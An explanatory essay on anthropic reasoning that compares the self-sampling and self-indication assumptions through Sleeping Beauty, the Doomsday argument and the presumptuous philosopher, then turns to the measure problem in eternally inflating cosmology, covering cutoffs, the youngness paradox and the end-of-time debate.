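# How self-locating uncertainty in a vast universe could distort an advanced agent's priors and decisions

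## What self-locating uncertainty is and how it is weighed

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Usually a glance at a watch or a street sign removes it. But when several observers have exactly the same evidence, none of them can find out which one it is by looking. Philosophers study such cases under the name anthropic reasoning. These cases arise in cosmology whenever a theory describes a universe large enough to hold many copies of the same observer, and they arise for a computer program as soon as its owners copy it.

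Suppose an AI system knows that its operators are running 1,000 identical instances of it at different sites, all with the same memory and the same inputs so far. Each instance will next receive a reading from a thermometer outside its building. The system knows the temperature at every site, and that 900 instances are running where it is below freezing and 100 where it is above. It has nothing left to learn about the world, but it still can't work out what its own reading will be, because it doesn't know which instance it is. The obvious answer is to expect a temperature below freezing with 90% confidence. It is harder to say what rule that answer follows from, and what the same rule implies when the number of instances is also uncertain.

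### Worlds and places within them

Philosophers use centred worlds to distinguish the two kinds of ignorance. A possible world is one complete way for everything to be. A centred world, written (w, i, t), is a possible world plus a marked individual and a marked time. An agent that is unsure what the world is like spreads its credence, or degree of belief, over different values of w. The thermometer system knows w and t and lacks only i. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga describes a man called O'Leary who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He wakes at one o'clock and again at two, by which time he has forgotten the first waking. Each time he wakes, he knows who and where he is but not the time, so he lacks only t.

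For such cases Elga proposes a principle of indifference: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar when they share the same possible world w and the agent could not tell which of the two it occupies. The second condition is easier to check for a program than for a person because, as Tomasik notes in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, one can compare the data streams that two programs have recorded.

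Without the restriction to a single w, a person would have to give equal credence to being an ordinary human in the actual world and to being a brain in a vat in some merely possible one, a claim that Elga calls absurd. Indifference governs how to divide credence among places inside a world, but not how much credence the world itself deserves.

Elga tried to derive the principle from a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, only Al wakes up; if tails, only the duplicate does. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should stay at 10% for heads. Together with two harmless premises, this implies an even split of credence between being Al and being the duplicate. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, found the argument circular, because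 the man stays at 10% only if he has already assumed the even split. When he wakes, he knows that "I am Al" and "heads" are either both true or both false, so his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al. If he starts at 50%, the calculation gives 10% for heads, but if he starts at 90%, it gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

Azhar and colleagues report Elga's answer that one may accept the 10% claim as a premise because it is appealing in its own right. They don't find it appealing, but they accept indifference as a reasonable default for an agent with no reason to lean either way, which is about as much as anyone has established for it. They also relay an objection from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who doubts that Al is entitled to any precise credence about his identity and suggests a range instead.

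### Two rules for weighing worlds

When rival hypotheses disagree about how many observers exist, an agent needs a rule linking its own existence and situation to its beliefs about the world, because indifference does not help in that case.

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a prior, its credence in each hypothesis before it takes some piece of evidence into account. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The dispute is over the likelihood, specifically how probable it is that *I* would have this evidence if a certain world is actual.

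Two rules for weighing self-locating uncertainty dominate the literature. Bostrom's *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000) introduced the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which every observer should reason as if they were a random sample from the set of all observers. His later book, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), narrowed that set to the observer's reference class, meaning the observers they treat themselves as drawn from. The book also gives the usual wording of the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), under which observers should, given that they exist and other things equal, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

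Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, turns both into formulas. Let prior(O) be the agent's credence in world O on the ordinary evidence. Let n(O) be the number of observers in O who have exactly the agent's evidence, and r(O) the number of observers in O who belong to its reference class. Then

SSA: P(O) ∝ prior(O) × n(O) / r(O)

SIA: P(O) ∝ prior(O) × n(O)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a world's credence is its right-hand side divided by the total for all worlds. SSA weights each world by a fraction, n(O) / r(O), while SIA uses the count n(O). Both rules then split each world's credence evenly among the places in it that the agent might occupy, as indifference requires. Bostrom treats SIA as an optional addition to SSA, which gives the same result because multiplying by r(O) and then by n(O) / r(O) leaves n(O). The reference class cancels, so SIA doesn't require choosing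 one, which Carlsmith counts as a large advantage.

Now suppose two worlds are equally likely on the ordinary evidence, a small one with 10 observers and a large one with 1,000. Each observer sits in the dark in a numbered room, knowing only this set-up and that it exists. The reference class includes all observers. Everyone in either world is in the agent's situation, so SSA gives the worlds equal weight (10/10 and 1,000/1,000) and the credences stay at one half. Under SIA the weights are 10 and 1,000, so the large world gets a credence of 1,000/1,010, about 99%.

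Then the lights go on, and the agent sees that its room is one of the first ten. Both worlds contain ten observers who see this, so SIA now gives 10 against 10, an even split. SSA gives 10/10 against 10/1,000, or odds of 100 to 1 for the small world.

| What the agent knows | Large world under SSA | Large world under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it exists | 50% | 99% |
| That it is among the first ten | 1% | 50% |

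In the dark, SIA gives each of the 1,010 possible rooms the same credence, 1/1,010. SSA gives each room in the small world 1/20 and each room in the large world 1/2,000, because it assigns half the credence to each world and divides that half equally among the world's rooms. Turning on the lights rules out 990 rooms, all in the large world, and both rules then rescale the remaining credences to sum to 1.

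The agent can't consistently stay at 50% both before and after the lights come on, as *Anthropic Bias* shows with a short argument. Had the agent found itself in room 500, it would have become certain of the large world. If one possible finding would raise its credence in the large world, the opposite finding must lower it, or its beliefs are inconsistent. So the agent must shift towards the small world when the lights come on, and the open question is what credence it should have had in the dark.

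### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known test case, a person is uncertain about what day it is rather than which person she is. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, erasing her memory of the first waking in between. She knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

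One camp answers 1/2 because the coin was fair, Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whatever happened, and she has apparently learned nothing since. The other camp answers 1/3 because she might be having any of three wakings, and only one of them follows heads. To apply the formulas, we count observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's experience, instead of whole observers. If the reference class is Beauty's wakings, SSA gives 1/2 and SIA gives 1/3.

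Carlsmith relays a persuasive argument for 1/3 from Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius. In their version of the experiment, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands heads, a bell rings an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. During the first hour, she should surely give 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and day. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves 1/3 for heads. SSA also gives 1/3 here, but it gives 1/2 if the researchers let her sleep through that Tuesday instead. It is hard to see why a waking she knows she isn't having should make such a difference.

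### The Doomsday argument

The main problem with SSA appears when the numbered rooms become birth ranks. This leads to the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter conceived in the early 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Somebody draws a ball without knowing which urn it came from, and it is number 7. If the two urns were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this is the ten-ball urn is now 0.99999. In the argument, humans numbered in order of birth replace the balls. A rank of around sixty billion is low if humanity is going to spread through the galaxy, but unremarkable if it dies out soon.

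Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N, where N is the number of humans who will ever live. Suppose, using Carlsmith's figures, that the ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics gives a 10% chance that humanity ends after 200 billion people and a 90% chance that it ends after 200 trillion. The second total is a thousand times the first, so updating on birth rank alone multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, from 1:9 to 1,000:9. Its probability rises from 10% to just over 99%.

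Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, shows that the factor 1/N has nothing to do with the beginning or end of history. It counts against any hypothesis that adds observers whom one knows one is not, wherever they live. Applied consistently, it counts against aliens, a large universe and even other people, since a reasoner who is alone in the world could not have been anyone else. Some of the factors exceed 10⁴⁰. Someone who reasoned this way and then saw a galaxy-spanning civilisation through a telescope would have to conclude that the astronomers were faking their data.

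Bostrom keeps SSA but gives up the fixed reference class. He counts observer-moments and lets the class depend on what the observer-moment knows. In the rooms example, an agent in the dark belongs with the other moments in the dark, which gives 50%. Once it has seen its number, it belongs with the moments that know they are in the first ten rooms. Those moments make up all of their class in both worlds, so the answer is still 50% and there is no Doomsday shift. He concedes that the choice of class remains partly subjective, but Bayesians already accept this in the choice of a prior. He wants to keep some form of SSA because random fluctuations in a sufficiently vast universe will produce someone who observes any given experimental result, so the bare fact that someone has seen a result supports no theory over another. To learn from an experiment, observers must be able to assume that they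 are probably not among those produced by such fluctuations.

Carlsmith accepts that need but uses it to argue against the reply. Suppose a million people exist whichever way a coin lands. If it lands heads, all of them get red jackets; if tails, one gets red and the rest get blue. Someone who sees that her jacket is red should be nearly certain of heads, and Bostrom agrees, because all evidence in a large universe works this way. Yet if the reference class is "moments that know they have red jackets", she is back at 50%. Bostrom therefore has to draw the class narrowly in one case and broadly in another that looks just like it. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, likewise shows algebraically that if the class contains only observer-moments indistinguishable from one's own, the posterior equals the prior, so evidence has no effect. One can therefore avoid the Doomsday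 conclusion only with a class that no one has said how to choose. Anyone who builds SSA into a machine has to specify that class and can't leave it to judgement, as a philosopher can.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA blocks the Doomsday argument. However many people are still to come, only one person has this agent's exact birth rank and memories, so n(O) is the same in both futures and the odds stay at 1 to 9. But SIA has a drawback, which Bostrom illustrates with a thought experiment that Carlsmith restates. Physicists have narrowed the field to two theories of a finite cosmos, one implying a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and a cheap experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable.

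The problem gets worse if they run the experiment anyway and the results favour the first theory by a million to one. The philosopher still favours the second by a million to one, down from a trillion to one. Most people who reject SIA do so because of this case. Ćirković adds that nobody has given a compelling independent reason to adopt the rule, which he regards as an ad hoc device for escaping the Doomsday argument. Lacki objects that nobody actually begins by thinking a galactic future is some 10²⁰ times likelier than extinction in 2100, then returns to even odds on learning what year it is.

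Carlsmith grants that the result is bad and defends SIA mostly by comparison. In one case, the Earth is at the centre of a sphere of space that is small on the first theory and large on the second, and everyone elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. Here the follower of SIA sensibly waits for the experiment, while the follower of SSA bets heavily on the small sphere without waiting. Lacki, who accepts neither rule, similarly observes that the Doomsday argument repeats the presumptuous philosopher's error in the opposite direction. SSA also requires near-certainty that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, if tails would lead to the creation of a million further people, and Carlsmith finds that harder to accept than overconfidence about cosmology.

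His other, deeper point is that the philosopher's reasoning is the same reasoning that gives 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, with a trillion wakings instead of two. Someone who accepts it in the small case needs a reason to reject it in the large one, and none is obvious. He also notes that a reasonable person isn't certain of SIA. If an agent had 90% confidence in SIA and 10% in SSA, and mixed the two in a simple way, its confidence in the second physical theory would never go far above 90% once the experiments had turned against that theory.

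This makes SIA the more coherent of the two rules, and the bell version of Sleeping Beauty also supports it, but the philosopher's bet looks no wiser. Carlsmith himself finds another version troubling. One can invent hypotheses in which the universe is full of people having exactly this experience, and increase their number faster than one's prior in the hypothesis falls. Under SIA, these hypotheses then outweigh every ordinary view of the world.

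### From credence to action

A standard model of a rational agent includes credences and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of the action's result in each possible situation by its credence in that situation, then adds the products. It takes the action with the highest total. Credences about the agent's own location enter this calculation like any others, so a mistake in them affects its decisions in the same way as a mistake about the weather.

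Suppose a planning system is considering a project worth 100 units of utility if humanity has the long future and −10 if it does not. Ordinary evidence puts the chance of the long future at 90%, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, and the system goes ahead. If it applies SSA to its designers' birth ranks, that chance falls below 1% and the expected utility drops to about −9, so it cancels the project even though neither its goals nor any measurement has changed. A system built on SIA would keep the project, but it would assign almost no value to paying for the physicists' cheap experiment.

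Elga's paper takes its title from a case in which uncertainty about self-location overturns a decision. Dr. Evil, in an impregnable base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. People he knows to be truthful send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. By indifference, Dr. Evil should now assign a credence of one half to being the duplicate, and if he dreads torture enough, he should surrender. His opponents can therefore change his decision without touching his base or his weapon, by making the duplicate and telling him about it.

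SSA can also affect decisions in a stranger way. In an example of Bostrom's that Ćirković discusses, astronomers expect a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. A world government resolves that after any burst it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live. If the multiplier is large enough, its members can conclude by SSA that the bursts will not happen, since otherwise they would be improbably early humans. Ćirković defends the inference, arguing that the probabilities measure ignorance and that nobody can use them to set up a contradiction in which an effect prevents its own cause. This may answer the objection that the inference is paradoxical, but some agents would still have a motive to pass such resolutions instead of building shelters. Whether an agent acts on that motive depends on its decision theory as well as its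 credences. The same is true of how it should bet when several copies of it face the same bet.

### When the counts are infinite

Every example so far has had a finite number of observers, and both formulas depend on that. SIA uses a total, n(O), and SSA uses a ratio, n(O) / r(O). If a world contains infinitely many observers with the agent's evidence, the total is infinite and the ratio is infinity over infinity, which has no definite value. Indifference also fails, because an equal share of probability for each of infinitely many places would have to be zero, and the zeros do not add up to 1.

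Carlsmith describes a case in which neither SIA nor SSA can support the common-sense conclusion. If a coin lands heads, God creates an endless line of people and gives a red jacket to one in every million and a blue jacket to the rest. If it lands tails, everyone in the line gets a red jacket. A person who finds that she is wearing red would like to conclude that the coin probably landed tails, but both lines contain infinitely many red jackets, so neither rule gives an answer. Gunter compares this to fishing. Catching one large fish in a finite lake suggests that most of the fish in it are large. But if every lake holds infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, we can no longer divide the number of large fish by the total.

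Even if an agent considers infinite worlds very unlikely, the natural extension of SIA makes it certain that it lives in one, because any prior above zero for an infinite population in its situation, multiplied by an infinite head count, outweighs every finite alternative. The agent then can't compare one infinite world with another. Under SSA, an agent that has narrowed its location down to a finite group instead becomes certain that the reference class is finite, and neither conclusion depends on evidence from physics.

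The natural fix is to replace the count with a density. One draws a sphere around some point, works out the fraction or the number per unit of volume inside it, and lets the sphere grow. This gives the sensible answer in the line of jackets, since the share of red settles at one in a million after heads and stays at 100% after tails. But the answer can depend on the shape of the boundary. Gunter discusses a flat universe, taken from Arntzenius and Dorr, in which observers fill only four wedges, each ten degrees wide, running outward from a centre along the points of the compass. The populated share is about 11% if measured with growing discs. With growing squares, it is about 9% if their sides face the wedges and 16% if their corners do. Gunter prefers the disc, arguing that nothing in the physics singles out a direction. In another example, populated and empty rings alternate, each with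 as much area as everything inside it. Even the disc fails there, because the share keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3 however large the disc gets.

Gunter thinks our universe is unlikely to have a large-scale structure of that kind. In an eternally inflating universe, however, new regions keep forming at an exponential rate, so the newest ones always make up a large part of whatever a boundary encloses. Different choices of boundary, which cosmologists call cutoffs, lead to very different predictions.

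## Why counting observers breaks down in an eternally inflating universe

Most cosmologists think a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, called inflation, preceded the hot, dense state usually known as the big bang. Inflation explains the size of the visible universe and the near-perfect evenness of the faint microwave radiation that fills it. In most versions of the theory, though, inflation never ends everywhere at once. It keeps producing new regions like ours, and with them an infinite number of observers. To get predictions from such a theory, cosmologists had to decide how to count these observers.

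### How inflation becomes eternal

In the simplest version, a field with a high and nearly constant energy density fills space and makes it expand exponentially. Physicists call this state a false vacuum because it is unstable and sooner or later decays. Where it decays, its energy turns into hot matter and radiation, the expansion slows, and galaxies can eventually form. To anyone who later lives there, the decay looks like a big bang. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, calls each region a pocket universe.

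A false vacuum decays like a radioactive substance, losing a fixed share in each interval, but it also expands. Guth illustrates this with a patch that triples in size while a third of it decays. This leaves one pocket universe and enough false vacuum for two patches as large as the original, each of which repeats the process. The number of inflating patches doubles every interval, so the false vacuum never runs out. After ten intervals there are 1,024 patches still inflating and 1,023 pocket universes. Just over half of those pocket universes, 512, formed in the last interval, and that share stays near one half however long the process runs.

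In other versions, a field rolls slowly down an energy slope instead of sitting in a false vacuum, and quantum fluctuations push it up or down along the way. While distances grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), a region's volume grows by a factor of e³ (about 20), and the region splits into about 20 regions that evolve independently. If the chance of a net upward move is more than 1 in 20, inflating regions multiply faster than they stop inflating. Guth considers the case for eternal inflation unassailable in the false-vacuum versions and somewhat less rigorous in these.

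Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, argues that we should expect to live in an eternally inflating universe. He assumes that physics allows at least one false vacuum that expands faster than it decays, that the universe had some chance of starting in a suitable state, and that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who share our data. Any nonzero chance of eternal inflation then outweighs every finite alternative, as it does under SIA. Freivogel acknowledges that his weighting is a version of the disputed answer to Sleeping Beauty. A cosmologist who rejects it has to judge whether we live in such a universe from the physics alone.

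*A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains a further reason physicists have to take the idea seriously. The cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than the natural scale for such a quantity. In string theory it can take an enormous number of values, and pocket universes with different values form inside one another. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies cannot form if the constant is much above 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the natural scale, so any observers will find it to be tiny. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that it is not zero, and its value is not far below Weinberg's limit. But calculating how probable that value was requires knowing what share of observers see each value, and there are infinitely many observers for every value that permits any.

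### Infinity divided by infinity

Guth points out that the share of positive integers that are odd depends on the order in which they are listed. Most people would say one half, which is right for the usual order 1, 2, 3, …. But in the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, two odd numbers come before each even one. Every integer still appears exactly once, yet the share of odd numbers approaches two thirds as more of the list is counted.

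Pocket universes have no standard order, so we can't dismiss one ordering of them as perverse, as we easily can with the second list of integers. No signal can pass from the birth of one pocket universe to the birth of another, so, according to relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which formed first.

A cutoff imposes an order. One chooses a time variable that applies throughout the multiverse (all the pocket universes and the inflating space between them), counts the events of types A and B that happen before time T, and defines their relative probability as

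P(A) / P(B) = the limit of N_A(T) / N_B(T) as T grows without bound.

The limit normally exists and doesn't depend on where the counting began, but it does depend on the choice of time variable. In an exponentially growing multiverse, events near the boundary never become a negligible share of the total as T increases, just as half of Guth's pocket universes are always new. Two boundaries of different shape can therefore give different answers however large T is. If the multiverse grew slowly, that share would become negligible and the shape of the boundary would stop mattering.

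Hartle and Srednicki suggest that cosmologists avoid counting observers and ask only whether a theory makes it likely that *someone, somewhere* gets the result we got. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, reply that this would end experimental science, much as Bostrom argued in defence of SSA. If a result has probability ε in any one laboratory, the chance that at least one of L laboratories gets it is 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε at one in a million and L at one billion, that chance is practically 1. Physicists would therefore have to know how many laboratories there are on other planets before rejecting any theory.

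### The youngness paradox

The most obvious time variable is proper time, the time an ordinary clock measures. A proper-time count starts with clocks set to zero throughout a patch of false vacuum. The clocks drift apart as space expands, and the count includes everything that happens before they reach a chosen time T.

Let H be the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating false vacuum. At late times its volume grows as exp(3Ht), with a 3 because space has three dimensions, and new regions form at a rate proportional to that volume. Regions that have reached age a at the cutoff formed at time T − a, at a rate proportional to exp(3H(T − a)). Regions older by d formed at a rate proportional to exp(3H(T − a − d)). Dividing the first by the second gives

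(regions of age a) / (regions of age a + d) = exp(3Hd).

The factor does not depend on the cutoff time T, so a later cutoff does not reduce it. If regions of both ages contain similar numbers of observers, the younger observers outnumber the older ones by the same factor.

Guth estimates that the false vacuum grows with a time constant of about 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so regions one second younger are more numerous by a factor of about exp(10³⁷). Differences in habitability are too small to offset this. Even if observers were 10¹⁰⁰ times rarer in the younger regions, the exponent would fall by only about 230.

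Guth then applies this to other civilisations. Suppose a civilisation as advanced as ours needs some minimum time to evolve. One that is a second more advanced needs a region at least a second older, and such regions are rarer by a factor of exp(10³⁷). So almost certainly nobody in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us. Guth notes that this might explain why searches for alien signals have failed, but he finds it more plausible that the counting method is wrong.

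Bousso, Freivogel and Yang used the paradox to derive a prediction that conflicts with measurement. They compared regions about as old as ours (13.7 billion years) with regions 13 billion years old. If the fastest vacuum expands on the shortest timescale physics allows, around 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the younger regions outnumber the older ones by a factor of about exp(10⁶⁰). Nobody observes a region's age directly, so they worked out what the proper-time cutoff implies for the temperature of the microwave background, which falls as a region ages. We measure 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but under this cutoff almost everyone should measure a higher temperature. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, report Max Tegmark's estimate that the chance of measuring less than 3 degrees would be 10 to the power −10⁵⁶.

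The preference for youth doesn't even stop at the youngest habitable planets. In the hot early universe, a quantum fluctuation will very occasionally assemble an observer with no planet at all. These "Boltzmann babies", as Bousso and his co-authors call them, are fantastically rare in any one region, but so many regions are young that they outnumber everyone else. (Boltzmann brains, which form in the same way in old, empty space, cause a separate problem.)

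Evidence would not readily correct this mistake in the prior as it does ordinary ones, because an agent would need something like 10⁶⁰ bits to overcome a factor of exp(10⁶⁰). Until it had them, it would do better to believe that its thermometer was broken than that its region was 13.7 billion years old. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) concludes more generally that when a measure fails, it fails "by double exponentials", and one should not trust it for any prediction.

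### Choosing a measure by elimination

Nobody could derive the right measure from fundamental physics, so Bousso and colleagues proposed finding it by elimination. They held measures to the usual standards for a theory, so a good one has to be simple, apply generally, give definite answers and agree with the data. The plan was to work out what the simplest candidates predict and discard those that observation contradicts. This looked practical because there were only a handful of candidates, and many of them failed badly.

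Cosmologists abandoned the proper-time cutoff early, though not everyone agrees that it was beyond repair. *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) traces the youngness paradox to a mistake in applying the cutoff. Different processes reach steady exponential growth at different times, so comparing them at the same clock time is biased against those that reach it later. A corrected version that allows for this avoids the paradox. Bousso and colleagues looked for such a correction and found none that removed all the conflicts with observation. Freivogel likewise could not extract from this work a simple, well-defined rule that did so. A repair that works for one toy model is not yet a measure, because it doesn't specify what to do in other cases.

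The *scale-factor cutoff*, one of the surviving proposals, measures time by expansion. Scale-factor time advances by one unit whenever the space around a clock has stretched by a factor of e, so dt = H dτ, where τ is proper time and H is here the local expansion rate. In the false vacuum, roughly 10³⁷ units pass in a second, but in our region a single unit takes about 14 billion years. Fast-inflating space gains no advantage from its speed, because all inflating space grows by the same factor per unit.

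The derivation of the youngness paradox still holds, but with d in the new units. The 700 million years between the two ages that Bousso and his colleagues compared is about 0.05 units. Regions 13 billion years old therefore outnumber those 13.7 billion years old by a factor of about exp(3 × 0.05), or 1.16, compared with exp(10⁶⁰) under the proper-time cutoff. For an age difference of one second, the younger regions outnumber the older by a few parts in 10¹⁸.

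The scale-factor cutoff assumes expansion, so it runs into trouble where matter collapses into galaxies. There, the paths of neighbouring clocks cross, and a single event can have two different times. A convention can settle such cases, but the result depends on exactly how the imaginary clocks move inside our galaxy. Freivogel knows of no observation that counts against the cutoff, but to him "it just seems wrong" that a prediction about the whole multiverse should depend on this motion.

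The *causal patch* approach, also called the causal diamond, counts only events that could send a signal to some point on a single path through space and time, instead of surveying the whole multiverse. The idea comes from work on black holes. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues explain in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) that a description covering both the inside and the outside of a black hole contains two copies of the same quantum information at once, which quantum mechanics forbids. No single observer could see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if a theory covers only what one observer could see.

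This cutoff removes the youngness paradox because the countless newborn regions elsewhere lie outside the patch and aren't counted. It also explains the observed cosmological constant well. Larger values are more common to begin with, but a large constant makes space accelerate early and sweeps matter out of the patch before observers evolve. The two effects balance if the acceleration begins at about the time when observers live, which is what we see.

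One of its defects is that the results depend on where the path starts, which isn't true of the cutoffs that cover the whole multiverse. Some paths also enter regions where the cosmological constant is zero and go on forever, so the count inside their patches can be infinite, and Bousso has to exclude those paths by definition. Both surviving measures also tend strongly to favour a negative cosmological constant, but ours is positive. Freivogel describes this as a hint of conflict, because too little is known about the possible vacua to be sure. Both measures also fail if any vacuum lasts long enough to fill up with Boltzmann brains.

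He is also encouraged that some of the proposals unexpectedly turned out to be equivalent. If the path starts in the most stable vacuum with positive energy, the causal patch gives the same probabilities as one of the global cutoffs. Under nearly the same conditions, the scale-factor cutoff matches a count of everything within a fixed distance of the path. By 2011 a long list of proposals had in effect shrunk to two, but this doesn't show that either is right.

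Physicists have also rejected counting rules on grounds other than observation. Under the unpublished "census taker" cutoff, an observer in a region that lasts forever counts everything that can send it a signal. Freivogel knows of no data against this rule. Physicists dislike it because whether we are counted at all would depend on the tension of the wall between our region and the census taker's. Their objection is a judgement about what makes a rule reasonable, like the judgements philosophers make about reference classes.

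### The sleeper and the end of time

Guth and Vanchurin devised a thought experiment that poses a problem even for the remaining methods of counting observers. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people will nap for one minute and which for one hour. When one of them wakes up, not knowing how long he slept, how confident should he be that his nap was the short one?

The coin was fair, so the natural answer is 50%. Counting the awakenings before a cutoff gives a different answer. Copies of this experiment are taking place throughout the multiverse, and their number grows by some factor Z in the 59 minutes between the two alarms. If Z were 9, for example, and 1,000 experiments had started more than an hour before the cutoff, then 9,000 would have started more than a minute before it. Awakenings from short naps would therefore outnumber those from long ones nine to one,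 and the sleeper should be 90% confident that his nap was short. A later cutoff raises both numbers but doesn't change the ratio.

Suppose he then goes straight back to sleep, and the experimenter wakes both people just over an hour after the toss. Every experiment that gets this far before the cutoff contributes one person of each kind, so his confidence drops back to 50%. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the real Z for 59 minutes exceeds 1 by only about two parts in 10¹⁴, so nobody would notice the effect, but a rule that behaves like this may not make sense at all.

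Bousso and colleagues think the shift to 90% makes sense only if time can end. In the illustration, 8,000 long nappers whose partners have already woken do not wake before the cutoff. On this reading they never wake, because the cutoff is a real end of time. Anyone who does wake has learned that time did not end during his nap, which is more likely if the nap was short, so the shift is ordinary Bayesian updating. At the second waking both people have survived the same hour, so surviving no longer favours either nap.

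If any process lasts Δt units of cutoff time, the cutoff interrupts a fraction 1 − exp(−γΔt) of cases, with γ close to 3. This fraction does not shrink as the cutoff moves later. Bousso and colleagues calculate a 50% chance that time will end within 3.3 billion years under the scale-factor cutoff, and within 3.7 billion under the causal patch. Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which they call the youngness paradox "in a new guise".

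An obvious objection is that the interrupted lives are an artefact of where one stops counting. The reply uses two imaginary civilisations, both growing exponentially, whose members are born at one o'clock by their own watches and die at two. In one, births suddenly cease, but everyone already alive survives until two. In the other, a comet kills everyone. A historian whose records stop before either event would find, in both cases, some people who had seen one o'clock but not yet two. Only the complete record shows whether lives really end early. An eternally inflating universe has no complete record from which to calculate frequencies, because the full set of lives is infinite. The cutoff therefore defines the population instead of sampling it, and that population includes the interrupted lives.

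"Eternal inflation predicts that time will end" doesn't insist that time will end, but it argues that anyone sure it won't must give up eternal inflation, the identification of probability with relative frequency, or the use of a purely geometric cutoff.

Guth and Vanchurin believe that one can keep all three. They treat the cutoff as a way to take a limit. Half of the integers from 1 to N cannot be doubled without exceeding N, however large N is, yet every integer can be doubled. The rule "add one" generates the integers before anyone counts them. The laws of physics likewise generate the whole infinite multiverse from its starting state, and the cutoff is applied only afterwards.

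On this second reading, the sleeper's 90% comes from a change of order. If we list all the naps in the multiverse by when they began, short and long ones alternate. If we list them by when they ended, the short ones come sooner, so they make up a larger share of the list up to any point. As with the odd integers, reordering the same set changes the share. Bousso and colleagues had argued that the share of short nappers can differ between the people who fall asleep and the people who wake up only if some sleepers never wake. Guth and Vanchurin point out that this holds for finite groups but not for infinite ones.

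Their account is consistent, but it comes at a price, which shows up in betting. With Z at 9, the measure implies that the sleeper breaks even if he wins $1 for a short nap and pays $9 for a long one, settling up when he wakes. It also implies that he breaks even on an even-money bet settled an hour after the toss. Suppose he accepts both, taking the long nap in the second:

| | Short nap | Long nap |
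|---|---|---|
| Bet settled on waking | +$1 | −$9 |
| Bet settled after an hour | −$1 | +$1 |
| Total | 0 | −$8 |

The sleeper can lose money but has no chance of a net gain. Gains and losses still balance across the multiverse, because at any cutoff many short nappers have collected their first dollar but not yet paid out the second. Guth and Vanchurin prove that an individual also breaks even on average at these odds if money earns interest at the multiverse's rate of expansion. The dollar he collects after one minute would then be worth $9 by the end of the hour, and his two possible totals would be +$8 and −$8. They remark that on Earth a bank that relied on such growth would be running a Ponzi scheme. They add that a sleeper who needs the money for rent at the end of the hour can ignore the 9 to 1 odds and bet according to the interest he can actually get.

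They also limit the bias to people who are unsure what time it is, such as the sleeper or a cosmologist who doesn't know how long civilisations take to evolve. Someone who knows her age has no reason to expect to die young.

Neither side claims to have found the correct measure. Guth and Vanchurin concede that their prescription has no physical mechanism behind it, and that a real end of time would provide one. Freivogel, who helped develop the other reading, admits that predicting an end of time without any obvious mechanism "seems wrong". That reading keeps the normal link between evidence and belief by adding an end of time for which there is no independent evidence. Guth and Vanchurin's reading avoids this, but a person can no longer use its probabilities to decide how to bet.

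### Measures as priors

The demand for a mechanism assumes that a measure is a piece of physics. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) instead ask why it seems bad for a theory to imply that almost everyone who performs an experiment gets one result and we get another, and how bad it is, given that the theory is logically consistent with what we saw. They develop a Bayesian framework for weighing evidence about the here and now against hypotheses about the whole world, including worlds with infinite populations, and use it to make sense of what cosmologists do.

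To weigh such evidence, an agent must divide its credence among the places it might occupy in each world. Where counting cannot determine that division, the agent must start with one, and a measure is one way to specify it. On this view a measure is a self-locating prior, judged like other priors by whether it is simple and whether someone who started from it could learn from ordinary experiments. It needs no mechanism, just as a preference for simple hypotheses needs none. Guth and Vanchurin's concession then weakens their position only slightly, although the sleeper's losing bets still count against their prior.

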